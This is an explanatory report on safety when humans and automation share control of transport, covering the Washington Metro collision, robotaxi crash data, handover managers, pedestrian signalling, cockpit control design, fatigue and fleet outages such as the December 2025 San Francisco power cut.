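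The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. If missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, 2 is the best of the four settings. If it is 10,000 times as bad, 1.5 is better. A needless stop can also be dangerous, since the car behind may not stop. Real cars make the tradeoff less severe by checking an object repeatedly or slowing gently while the score is uncertain. But checking takes time, and a delay meant to suppress false alarms was a factor in the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

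### The train that disappeared

On June 22, 2009, an automatic control system on the Washington Metro drove one train into the back of another near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the collision to the train-detection equipment.

Metro divides its track into about 3,000 electrical circuits. In each one, a transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. When a train rolls onto the circuit, its wheels divert the signal, the receiver gets nothing, and the system records the track as occupied. The design is meant to fail safely: a cut cable also stops the signal, so the system records empty track as occupied, which only delays trains.

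At Fort Totten the fault had the opposite effect, and for five days the track circuit reported empty track under almost every train. On June 17 technicians had finished replacing a component and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 percent to make the circuit work. An unwanted oscillation in the transmitter had been leaking into the receiver through the equipment racks, and the extra power made it strong enough to register as the real signal.

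Nobody was hurt at first, because most trains that the system failed to detect soon reappeared. An undetected train received no speed command, which counted as an order to stop, but it usually had enough momentum to roll into the next circuit, where the system detected it again. On June 22 one operator, driving manually in congestion, entered the faulty circuit at about 25 mph, although the system had authorised 45, and his train stopped entirely inside it. The train behind also stopped, as it should have, but after 39 seconds the system, which could not detect the train ahead, sent it a command to go at 55 mph.

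The operator of the second train could not make up for the fault. A curve and a fence hid the stopped train at first, and she had no reason to doubt the command to go, because trains on that line often paused and restarted. Once she could see the train ahead, she still had to realise that it was stationary and that the automation was not braking. Investigators found the emergency brake applied but concluded that she had not had enough time to stop.

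Controllers elsewhere could see the whole line on a display, but it used the same circuits and was not built to warn of collisions. Its software raised alarms when circuits misbehaved. Each week there were about 5,000 alarms for empty track that read as occupied and 3,000 for the more dangerous error, occupied track that read as empty. That is roughly one alarm every 75 seconds. The alarms also cleared themselves without anyone acknowledging them. NTSB judged that this would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers. The threshold was low enough to catch every fault, but it produced so many alarms that people stopped responding, and the system as a whole missed the fault.

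The speed-setting software also lacked context that any passenger could supply. It used only the current state of the circuits and kept no record of past states, so a train could disappear from detection in the middle of the line without triggering a stop. After the accident, Metro's engineers began reviewing, twice a day, a report of circuits that had lost trains. They also started work on a better program that would consider each train's length and how fast it could have moved. Neither measure needed new sensors. Metro already had a test procedure that would have exposed the Fort Totten fault, written after two near-collisions from lost trains near Rosslyn station in 2005, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew about it.

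### Dusk and turns

If machines have characteristic blind spots, their crashes should cluster in particular conditions. To look for such clusters, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 crashes of highly automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars. They matched the crashes by location (the same place or a similar one within five miles), road type, day of the week and time of day. They then used a regression to find which circumstances distinguished the automated cars' crashes from the matched crashes of human-driven cars.

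| Circumstance | Odds ratio, automated to human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32–0.66 |
| Going straight | 0.30 | 0.18–0.50 |

For dusk, the study suggests that cameras adapt poorly to changing light and that shadows and reflections confuse object recognition. For turns, it suggests limited sensor coverage and the difficulty of judging oncoming traffic. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test either.

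Abdel-Aty and Ding report that automated cars crash more often than human-driven ones at dawn, at dusk and when turning. Their study can't support that because it contains only crashes, so it can't measure each group's crashes per mile. They call a direct comparison of that kind unworkable because the two groups drive such different distances. Suppose that over the same miles people have 100 crashes in daylight and 10 at dusk, while automated cars have 10 and 5. The automated cars are safer in both conditions, yet the odds ratio for dusk is (5 ÷ 10) ÷ (10 ÷ 100), which is 5. The finding could mean that automated cars are dangerous at dusk, that their advantage shrinks at dusk, or that they drive more at dusk than other cars do.

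The dusk figure is also uncertain. In the full data, 3.5 percent of automated crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9 percent of human ones, which is the opposite of the pattern in the matched analysis. (The 3.5 percent includes driver-assistance systems, which the matched analysis leaves out.) If the share was similar among the 548 matched crashes, the estimate is based on about 19 of them. Some crashes counted as automated happened while a person was driving. This was true of 72 percent of the 67 crashes in the full data in which a highly automated car hit the vehicle ahead.

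The crashes date from 2023 and earlier, and come from many companies at different stages of development. More recent figures from one company suggest the opposite for turning. Waymo reported 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Most difficult turns happen at intersections, though the figure also includes cars going straight. By June 2026, over nearly five times the distance, Waymo reported 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo does not publish results by light conditions, so the question about dusk is still open. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, which removes some of the surprises sensors would otherwise have to handle.

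### When neither can see

People and machines can make up for each other's blind spots when those blind spots have different causes. Tiredness can make a driver miss something without affecting the car's radar, and a driver may easily see reflective strips that a program misreads. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite a detection range of over 150 metres for radar in fog or rain, against about 10 metres for a driver's eyes, although visibility falls to 10 metres only in exceptionally thick fog.

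Cameras and eyes are a poor pair because both depend on visible light, so low sun or dust blinds both at once. Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on this pair, since it steers and brakes using cameras alone while a driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes in glare, dust or similar conditions, one of them fatal. Radar would have kept working through the glare, though its coarse picture might not have been enough to drive on.

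Bad conditions can also coincide. Fuchs and colleagues collected US figures showing about 39,700 injury crashes in fog and similar weather from 2016 to 2020, nearly half of them also in darkness. The figures don't include distance driven, so we can't tell from them how much more dangerous the combination is. Still, fog in darkness would keep both a driver and a camera from seeing enough, so swapping control between them would not help. The remaining options are to slow down until the car can stop within the distance at which the driver or a sensor can reliably detect an obstacle, or to stay off the road.

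### Giving control to whichever side sees better

When only the human or only the automation can't see something, a third component could give control to the other. Fuchs and colleagues built such a component, which they call a manager, and tested it in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. The simulated human and automation drove equally well and differed only in what they could detect. The researchers blocked parts of their views, added fog or darkness for the human, and made the automation unable to recognise cars of a certain colour. At every step, the manager received both drivers' views, the weather, the light and the distance left to travel, and chose which driver would take control.

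The simulated car had to get through a T-junction or a crossroads without hitting crossing traffic. The manager learned by trial and error, without being given rules about fog or colours. It received a single reward at the end of each trip, with 100 points for reaching the destination and minus 100 for failing. It also lost a point for each time step and for each change of control that it immediately reversed.

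The manager had no avoidable collisions (ones the other driver would have prevented) in any of the conditions. It did equally well when the researchers added noise to its information about the fog or darkness. A manager that chose at random, at intervals of one to four seconds, had up to 26 avoidable collisions in a single condition. When both drivers' views were bad enough, the trained manager usually failed too. It could only choose a driver, and could not slow the car until one of them could see.

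The result shows that a program can learn which impairments matter without being told. But the manager received exactly what each driver could see, and in a real car nobody can directly observe what the driver has perceived. Eye tracking gives only the direction of gaze, and the radiologists who looked at the gorilla without noticing it show that people can miss what they look at. Fuchs and colleagues also assumed that both drivers were always paying attention and ready to take over. In one condition at the T-junction, the manager changed control about 31 times on a trip of around 17 seconds, and made about 17 further changes that it immediately reversed, although either driver could have managed the trip alone. No person could drive that way. Penalising every change, as the researchers suggest for later work, might help.

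The value of a manager depends heavily on how often it picks the wrong side. Suppose that in any situation one side misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the other misses 1 in 10, and that each is the worse one half the time. Relying always on the same side misses about 5 percent of hazards. If the manager picks the wrong side with probability *q*, the share missed is

0.001 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q*

A manager that always chooses correctly misses 0.1 percent. One that chooses wrongly once in a hundred times misses 0.2 percent, and one that chooses wrongly once in ten misses 1.1 percent. Even the least accurate of these is far better than no manager, but most of its misses come from choosing wrongly. Detecting that one side is blind is also a sensing task, with its own threshold, false alarms and misses.

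The Tesla investigation shows how this can go wrong outside a simulator. Tesla began relying on cameras alone in mid-2021 and added software to detect when their view had degraded and warn the driver. In the nine crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of them. It has also said that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated detection software. The agency moved the case to a formal engineering analysis, which covers 3.2 million cars and is required before a recall (Chakraborty, 2026).

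Nine crashes are too few to estimate how often the detection software fails, particularly as NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden others. The sample also contains only failures, because a warning that worked would leave no crash to report. The mechanism is still worrying because glare that hides a car ahead can also remove the evidence that anything is hidden. A washed-out image of a road with a car on it may look much like an image of an empty road, so a monitor that uses the same cameras is likely to fail when they do. A radar echo with no matching object in the camera image would be better evidence that the cameras are missing something, as would a car ahead that was in the image a second ago and has disappeared without leaving the lane.

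## Signals exchanged without words

A driver who has seen a pedestrian still has to work out whether that person is about to cross. People mostly show each other such intentions by how they move. A pedestrian who slows at the kerb and looks up the road probably wants to cross, and a driver who eases off 40 metres away is probably giving way. This is implicit communication, which conveys intent through movement, posture, gaze, timing or force, whereas a horn or a wave is an explicit signal. It prevents errors because each person adjusts to what the other seems about to do. It also reveals errors early, because a pedestrian can see that a car isn't slowing when it should before it arrives.

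People are good at reading each other's intentions in traffic. When researchers asked drivers on a ring road around Athens to comment aloud on the traffic, 360 of their 929 remarks were about other road users' behaviour, and 90 of those anticipated what someone meant to do. Hale and Heijer estimated in 2006 that Dutch road users meet about 650 billion times a year at junctions, while overtaking or while crossing, and that roughly one meeting in 67,000 ends in an accident. This rate is rough because it assumes 10,000 lesser accidents for every fatal one, and it reflects how pairs of people perform together, with one often making room for the other's error.

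### How people settle who goes first

Official advice is for pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers before crossing. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. No driver honked and two flashed their lights. About 4 percent of the drivers whose hands the observers could record made a gesture, as did about 6 percent of pedestrians. But 89 percent of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. At a zebra crossing in Munich, 73 percent of vehicles slowed for the pedestrian, compared with 0 to 30 percent at the places where drivers had priority.

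The observers gave up recording eye contact after a pilot study because they couldn't tell when it had happened. In a questionnaire straight after crossing, 27 percent of pedestrians reported using it, but that figure may be too high. Other researchers showed people pictures of an approaching car in nine lighting conditions. In typical light, more than 90 percent could not tell where the driver was looking when the car was 15 metres away, or see a driver at all at 30 metres. A surprised driver at 25 mph needs about 26 metres to stop, so eye contact at 15 metres comes too late unless the driver is already braking.

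*Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2017), a study of video from busy streets, likewise found that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent" and that vehicle movement mattered more. But Lee and colleagues studied roads with a 50 km/h limit and avoided rush hour, and they expect more gestures at low speed and close range. *Gesture Matters* (2026) cites research in which fewer than 2 percent of pedestrians made explicit gestures, although gestures became necessary when the rules could not settle who should go. Two drivers who reach a four-way stop together, for example, may need a wave to get moving.

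### When one of the two is a machine

In February 2016, one of Google's test cars in Mountain View hit the side of a bus while pulling out around some sandbags. The software had predicted that the bus would slow down or let the car in. The test driver, who had watched the bus in the mirror, made the same mistake. But a person who expects a bus to yield usually keeps checking whether it does, and can abandon the move when the gap starts to close.

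Pauses and waves are harder to read. Someone who stops at the kerb to answer a phone looks much like someone waiting to cross. Stopping for that person is a harmless error, and a human driver would move on once waved through. A car that can't interpret the wave stays where it is, and the person may then step out just as the car starts moving. Pedestrians may also gesture more to driverless cars than to human drivers. *Gesture Matters* cites a virtual-reality study in which pedestrians gestured in 70 percent of their encounters with automated cars. People may gesture more in a headset than on a street, so the figure shows only that a low gesture rate between humans is a poor guide to how often robotaxis will encounter gestures.

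The machine's own movements can mislead too, even when they are safe. Suppose a car travelling at 25 mph is going to stop for a pedestrian. If it brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second every second, it starts 42 metres away and slows visibly for seven and a half seconds. If it brakes at 7 metres per second every second, it starts 9 metres away and stops in 1.6 seconds. The car stops at the same line either way, but in the second case the pedestrian sees it coming at full speed until it is almost there, and will probably stay on the kerb or run.

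Drivers behind an automated car face the same problem. Of 115 collisions that companies reported in California between 2014 and 2019 while a car was driving itself, 68 were rear impacts. Part of the explanation may be that a human driver who foresees a cut-in slows down early, while software that waits for the cut-in has to brake hard. Eight of the 68 happened while another vehicle was intruding into the automated car's lane. One remedy, prototyped in a simulator, uses the human's foresight. The person in the driver's seat looks at a car that seems about to cut in and presses a button, and the automation then gives more weight to slowing down or changing lanes.

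Rear-end crashes are still the most common serious crashes for robotaxis. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a red light, where any driver should expect a stopped car, so those crashes are weak evidence of confusing driving. Rear-end crashes also make up a large share partly because Waymo's cars have so few crashes of other kinds. Teoh and colleagues found, in data up to 2024, that Waymo's cars were hit from behind less often per mile than cars with human drivers.

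A few cases fit the theory. Understanding AI found two rear-end crashes that may have followed needless braking. In one, the car braked for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. Most of Waymo's other possible errors were also stops in the wrong place. One car stopped inside a crosswalk in Palo Alto to yield to a cyclist, who ran a red light and hit the car. Another mistakenly entered a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't qualified to drive on, and stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. A fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Drivers joining a freeway expect the car ahead to be speeding up, so even a stationary car in plain view can surprise them.

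### Teaching the cars to be pushier

For years, a Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would wait, but Bindley (2025) described in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* how that changed. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told her the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because passive ones disrupt traffic, particularly in San Francisco. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the cars now hesitate for less time and pass obstacles more closely.

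This has a safety argument as well as a commercial one. A car that goes promptly when its turn comes is easier to predict than one that creeps, stops and creeps again, which gives everyone else at the junction contradictory signals. But some of what Bindley's witnesses saw had little to do with being predictable. One car changed lanes without signalling, and police in San Bruno pulled over another after an illegal U-turn. A man on a crosswalk told her that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. A human taxi driver might do the same, but the man was startled because he had learned to expect better from a Waymo.

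Nobody has published crash rates from before and after the change, so its effect on safety is unknown. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers the older cars that drove more politely, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. San Francisco's crowded streets, where drivers have to negotiate more, might explain part of that gap, though the two cities differ in many other ways. Most of the crashes that Understanding AI reviewed happened after witnesses began to notice the new style, and in nearly all the cases where Waymo may have been at fault, the error was still too much caution.

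### Displays on the outside of the car

Engineers could instead give the car a way to signal what it is about to do. Google applied for a patent on the idea in 2013, and designers have since proposed light strips, projected zebra crossings, text panels and headlamps that look like eyes. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, examined 620 publications on such displays. Researchers broadly agree that a display should describe what the car is doing rather than tell the pedestrian what to do, because someone else could read "cross now" and step in front of a different car.

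Researchers still disagree about whether automated cars need displays at all. Supporters argue that a display can replace the driver's nod and correct pedestrians who misread the car's movement. Critics reply that pedestrians already judge by movement, that people may come to rely on the display too much, and that the many designs will confuse them. Virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while trials with physical prototypes give more mixed results. Only 14 of the studies looked at malfunctions, misleading signals and excessive trust, and only ten looked at streets where automated cars already operate.

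What people say they need from a driver also differs from what they use. In one study, researchers fitted a dummy steering wheel to a right-hand-drive car and hid the real one, so that pedestrians would watch the wrong seat. Many said they would not cross in front of a driverless car because nobody could confirm having seen them. Yet Tran and colleagues report that in trials where the driver hid inside a costume that looked like a car seat, people largely read the car's movements as they would any other car's.

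A car's movement can't communicate everything clearly to pedestrians. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) tested ways for a car to show pedestrians how confident it was. When its confidence was low, people understood an explicit display better than a change in the car's movement, probably because they already take irregular slowing to mean something else. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) starts from the meanings people already give to movement and plans the car's behavior using a model of how pedestrians and cars interact.

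Self-driving cars should probably show that they are giving way by braking, and use displays only for facts that movement can't convey. Waymo's practice is close to this. The dome on the roof of its cars was introduced in 2020 to help riders find the right car, and by 2023 it could also warn cyclists that a door was about to open. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. Existing rules on vehicle lighting limit the colours, positions and flashing patterns that designers can choose, which also limits how many different sets of signals pedestrians would have to learn.

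### What crews notice without being told

People who work side by side learn a lot from talk and movements that aren't directed at them. The sociologists Christian Heath and Paul Luff studied a London Underground control room in the early 1990s. They described how the assistant who made passenger announcements overheard the controller talking to train drivers and began changing the announcements before anyone asked. Pilots likewise notice a colleague's hand moving towards the wrong lever. This monitoring takes almost no effort, and it can catch an error like this before the hand reaches the lever.

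Automation can remove these cues. The psychologist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the trouble with automation was poor feedback rather than too much automation. He imagined a captain who hands the controls to a first officer while the aircraft is slowly going out of balance. The first officer has to hold the wheel further and further over and would eventually mention it. An autopilot makes the same corrections silently. When it can no longer correct the imbalance, the crew gets back an aircraft that is already close to going out of control.

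Norman also used a real incident, in which a captain noticed that the wheel was turned to the right while the autopilot was flying. When he had the first officer disconnect the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll because fuel was pouring out of one wing. The autopilot moved the same wheel that the pilots used, so the wheel's position worked as a fuel warning, although nobody had designed it as one.

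More feedback isn't always better, as the thousands of weekly alarms in Washington Metro's control room showed. Norman wanted feedback more like a colleague's passing comment, which requires a machine that can judge what is worth mentioning. That is more feasible now than it was in 1990, but a system that misjudges what matters will still fail to alert people when it should.

Boeing and Airbus handle these cues differently. On Boeing airliners, a linkage joins the two pilots' control columns, so each pilot can see and feel the other's movements. The autopilot moves the columns too. Since the A320, Airbus has given each pilot a sidestick on the outer side of the seat. The sticks aren't linked, and they stay centred while the autopilot flies. If both pilots move their sticks, the computers add the two inputs, up to the maximum for one stick, and a recorded voice announces "dual input". Either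 pilot can take over by holding down a button.

With unlinked sidesticks, the monitoring pilot has to work out what the other is doing from the instruments and the aircraft's response. On Flight 447, one pilot held his stick back for much of the fall, and the others didn't grasp this in time. Linked columns let pilots feel each other's inputs directly, and therefore sooner, but they may still misinterpret them. In April 2022, the two pilots of an Air France Boeing 777 approaching Paris pushed and pulled against each other hard enough to separate their columns, without realising that both of them were flying. Each felt a force but attributed it to something other than the other pilot. Gulfstream's G500 business jet has a third design, in which motors make each sidestick follow the other.

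### A simulated AI pilot that failed on schedule

Some teams cannot rely on glances or shared controls. In one experiment, researchers recruited 22 pairs of people in and around Arizona State University to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. One person navigated, the other worked the camera, and a third team member, whom the pair believed to be an AI, was the pilot. The pilot was actually an experimenter in another room, who followed a script so that the failures would be the same for every team. All three communicated only by text chat.

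Each team flew ten 40-minute missions over two days. In every mission after the first, the researchers introduced a display failure and a failure of the supposed AI. In the display failure, the pilot or the photographer lost information such as altitude and had to get it from a teammate. In the other, the supposed AI repeated a question that someone had already answered, flew on before the photographer had taken the picture, or kept adjusting the altitude for the wrong target.

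The researchers divided the messages into "pushing", which is offering information before anyone asks, and "pulling", which is asking for it. Pushing is the closest thing to implicit coordination in a chat window, because the sender has to anticipate what a teammate needs. The table gives messages per minute for the eight best teams and the seven worst.

| Situation | Best teams, pushing | Worst teams, pushing | Best teams, pulling | Worst teams, pulling |
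|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Display failure | 1.59 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| AI failure | 2.04 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.39 |

The best teams communicated more when the AI failed than when a display did. The worst teams responded to both failures in much the same way, even though a failing AI teammate needs more help than a failed display. The researchers had expected good teams to ask fewer questions as the failures got harder, but these teams asked more. The total number of chat messages did not differ between the groups.

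This doesn't prove that pushing information makes teams succeed, because the researchers ranked the teams partly by how many failures they overcame, and teams could overcome a failure only by sending the right message. The counts also included the pilot's messages, so some of the extra questions during AI failures may have been the failing AI repeating itself. The experiment does show how much people had to put into words when a machine teammate gave no other sign of being confused. A human pilot preparing for the wrong target might have revealed the mistake by looking at the wrong part of the map.

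### Reading a machine's error in a person's face

Signals can also go from the person to the machine. If a robot arm reaches for the wrong part, the person beside it may frown, lean back or look at the right one. In a paper on human-robot interaction (HRI), *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) propose that robots use such reactions to detect errors that their own sensors miss. The proposal suits persistent errors particularly well, because a program that is wrong about an object will usually be wrong again when it checks its own work, while the person's judgment comes from a different source.

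Other researchers have trained programs to recognise a robot's errors from people's facial expressions, from head and shoulder movements, and from gaze combined with speech. People react faster to more severe errors, and their reactions grow from raised eyebrows to speech as the error unfolds. But they smile, nod and shake their heads less when no one else is present, as when someone works alone with a robot, and some errors draw no reaction at all. A frown may be about the robot, a headache or the light, so Bremers and colleagues advise treating a reaction as something that tends to accompany errors, without trying to decide what the person feels.

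Even a fairly good detector of people's reactions to robot errors would raise mostly false alarms if the robot were reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that it catches 80 percent of errors and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of correct actions. If the robot gets one action in ten wrong, 10,000 actions produce 800 true alarms and 450 false ones. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, they produce 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about six alarms in seven are false. For any detector with a fixed false-alarm rate, the share of false alarms grows as the robot improves. A detected reaction is therefore better evidence when something else, such as an unexpected force on the gripper, points to the same error. Pausing has little downside, so it requires much less evidence than reversing an action.

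A car can measure the force of a hand on the steering wheel, but that force doesn't reliably show what the driver intends. In January 2026, according to Understanding AI, a safety driver in a May Mobility vehicle in Atlanta fell asleep with his right hand on the wheel. His hand kept the car from steering, as a deliberate correction would have, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

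## Rest, repair and outages

The safety driver who fell asleep in Atlanta still had a hand on the wheel, but nobody was supervising the car. Engineers call the share of time in which a person or machine can do its job its availability:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to restore)

If a driver's attention lapses for 2 seconds after every 10 minutes of driving, the driver's availability is 600 ÷ 602, or 99.7 percent. A machine that fails after every 1,000 hours of operation and takes 8 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000 ÷ 1,008, or 99.2 percent. If better parts increased the time between failures to 2,400 hours, the machine would have the same availability as the driver. Over 2,408 hours, each would be unavailable for 8 hours, the driver in 14,400 lapses of 2 seconds and the machine in a single outage.

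The danger of a gap depends on how long the task can wait. At 70 mph a car covers 63 metres in 2 seconds, which is usually harmless on an empty road but can be fatal behind a braking lorry. The driver's 2-second gap is unpredictable and too short for a substitute to step in, whereas the machine's owner knows about the 8-hour gap and can send a replacement, if there is one. The formula also treats a breakdown in the garage the same as one on a motorway.

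### What lost sleep does

In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept 40 people awake for 28 hours and tested their hand-eye coordination. On another day they gave the same people alcohol. After 17 hours awake, the participants did about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for drivers in much of Europe. After 24 hours, they did about as badly as with a level of 0.10 percent.

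Smaller shortages of sleep add up. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed for two weeks. By the end, those who had six hours or less performed as badly as people who had missed up to two whole nights of sleep. The sleep-restricted adults were largely unaware of their decline, so asking people whether they are fit to drive is a poor test.

In 2016, Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated how short sleep affects crash rates, using the same NHTSA survey that produced the 94 percent figure. Drivers who had slept four to five hours in the previous day had about 4.3 times the crash rate of those who had slept at least seven, and drivers who had slept less than four had about 11.5 times the rate. Tefft inferred these rates by comparing drivers who contributed to a crash with drivers who were in a crash but did not contribute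 to it. The drivers reported their own sleep, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

Regulators respond by limiting hours. American lorry drivers may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and then need 10 hours off. The duty limit for a two-pilot US airline crew ranges from 9 to 14 hours, depending on when they start and how many flights they make, with the shortest limits for duties that start at night. These rules guarantee drivers and pilots time for sleep, but can't ensure that they use it to sleep.

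When people rest, someone else also has to do their work. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found that junior doctors in intensive care made serious errors 36 percent more often on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more than on one without them. In 2020, Landrigan's group repeated the comparison in six children's intensive care units and found the opposite, with 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the shorter shifts and 79 on the long ones. Doctors on the shorter shifts had an average of 8.8 patients each, compared with 6.7 on the long ones, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. Shorter shifts probably help, but only if the hospital hires enough people to cover the hours.

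### When a pilot collapses

Illness can also incapacitate someone without warning. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted reports of incapacitated pilots from 2010 to 2014 and found about one for every 34,000 flights by large airliners. Stomach illness was the most common cause.

With two pilots aboard, that is a chance of about one in 68,000 per pilot per flight. If the causes were independent, both pilots would be incapacitated on one flight in 4.6 billion. If one case in a hundred had a shared cause, such as a bad meal, it would happen on about one flight in 7 million, which is a reason for pilots to eat different meals. If 40 million flights a year each had only one pilot, that pilot would be incapacitated on nearly 600 of them. Many of those flights would still land safely, because the Australian reports include mild cases and pilots dazzled by lasers.

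The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to assess the risks of two ways of flying airliners with fewer pilots. Under "extended minimum crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, so long flights would need fewer pilots aboard. Under single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be at the controls for the whole flight. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluates the centre's simulator experiments, which examined a lone pilot's workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and after something failed.

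The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that a level of safety equivalent to normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated" for the version with a resting pilot, according to African Pilot. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacity, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking among the risks that today's cockpits could not adequately mitigate. "Rules out" is too strong, because AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. It also reports that the study took the current cockpit as its reference. The study did not show that flying with one pilot must be more dangerous, and a cockpit that could reliably detect a collapsed pilot and land by itself would be a reason to reconsider.

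In February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. The autopilot flew the plane for about ten minutes with nobody in control, until the captain got back in and diverted to Madrid. The autopilot could manage for that long in routine cruise, but an emergency would have needed a pilot sooner.

A resting colleague is only a partial remedy. On Flight 447 the captain was on his break when the autopilot disconnected. He reached the cockpit about a minute and a half later, and the plane hit the sea less than three minutes after that. Someone woken from deep sleep would also be groggy at first, an effect called sleep inertia. EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"* covers this effect.

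### Why machines stop

Scheduled maintenance is the easiest kind of machine downtime to manage, because the operator picks the date. American nuclear reactors stop for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, usually for about a month, and their owners spread these stops over spring and autumn, when people use less electricity.

Operators can stagger software updates too. An update may take only a few minutes, but a bad one can cause a mass outage. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but people had to restart many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. Updating a few thousand machines first would probably have exposed the fault.

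A machine that is working properly can also stop because it loses its network or power, or because of conditions around it. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city that November after cars got stuck on flooded streets.

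A grounded machine may still work, but regulators or the manufacturer no longer trust it. After a JetBlue A320 pitched down by itself in October 2025, EASA issued an emergency directive on November 28. From the next day, airlines had to make sure that each aircraft's elevator and aileron computers were serviceable before it flew again. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) describes operators of some 6,000 aircraft rushing to do the work over a weekend. That was more than half of the world's A320-family fleet, according to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). Most of the jets only needed to go back to earlier software, and by December 1 Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were left to fix.

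| Stoppage | Units | How long | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019 | 387 aircraft | 20 months in the US | Software that relied on one sensor |
| Airbus A320 family, November 2025 | About 6,000 aircraft | Mostly one weekend | Flight computers vulnerable to solar radiation |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | 829 cars in the affected area | Service suspended overnight | Power cut, then a backlog of requests for remote help |
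| Baidu, Wuhan, March 2026 | 100 to 200 cars | Up to two hours on the road, four months out of service | "System failure", details unpublished |

The A320 action affected far more vehicles than the robotaxi stoppages, but it was much safer because airlines did the work on the ground, while the robotaxis stopped in traffic.

### San Francisco in the dark

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes waits for a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

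The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for hours the cars coped. At about 3 PM Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM requests for remote help began to far exceed their usual volume, according to the company's filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026). Answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out. The same fire had disrupted the traffic lights, the depots and remote help.

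Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, so SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, was counting stops when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. That leaves at most 64 in which someone had to retrieve the car, consistent with the authority's count of at least 63. Waymo did not tell the city how long its disabled cars obstructed traffic.

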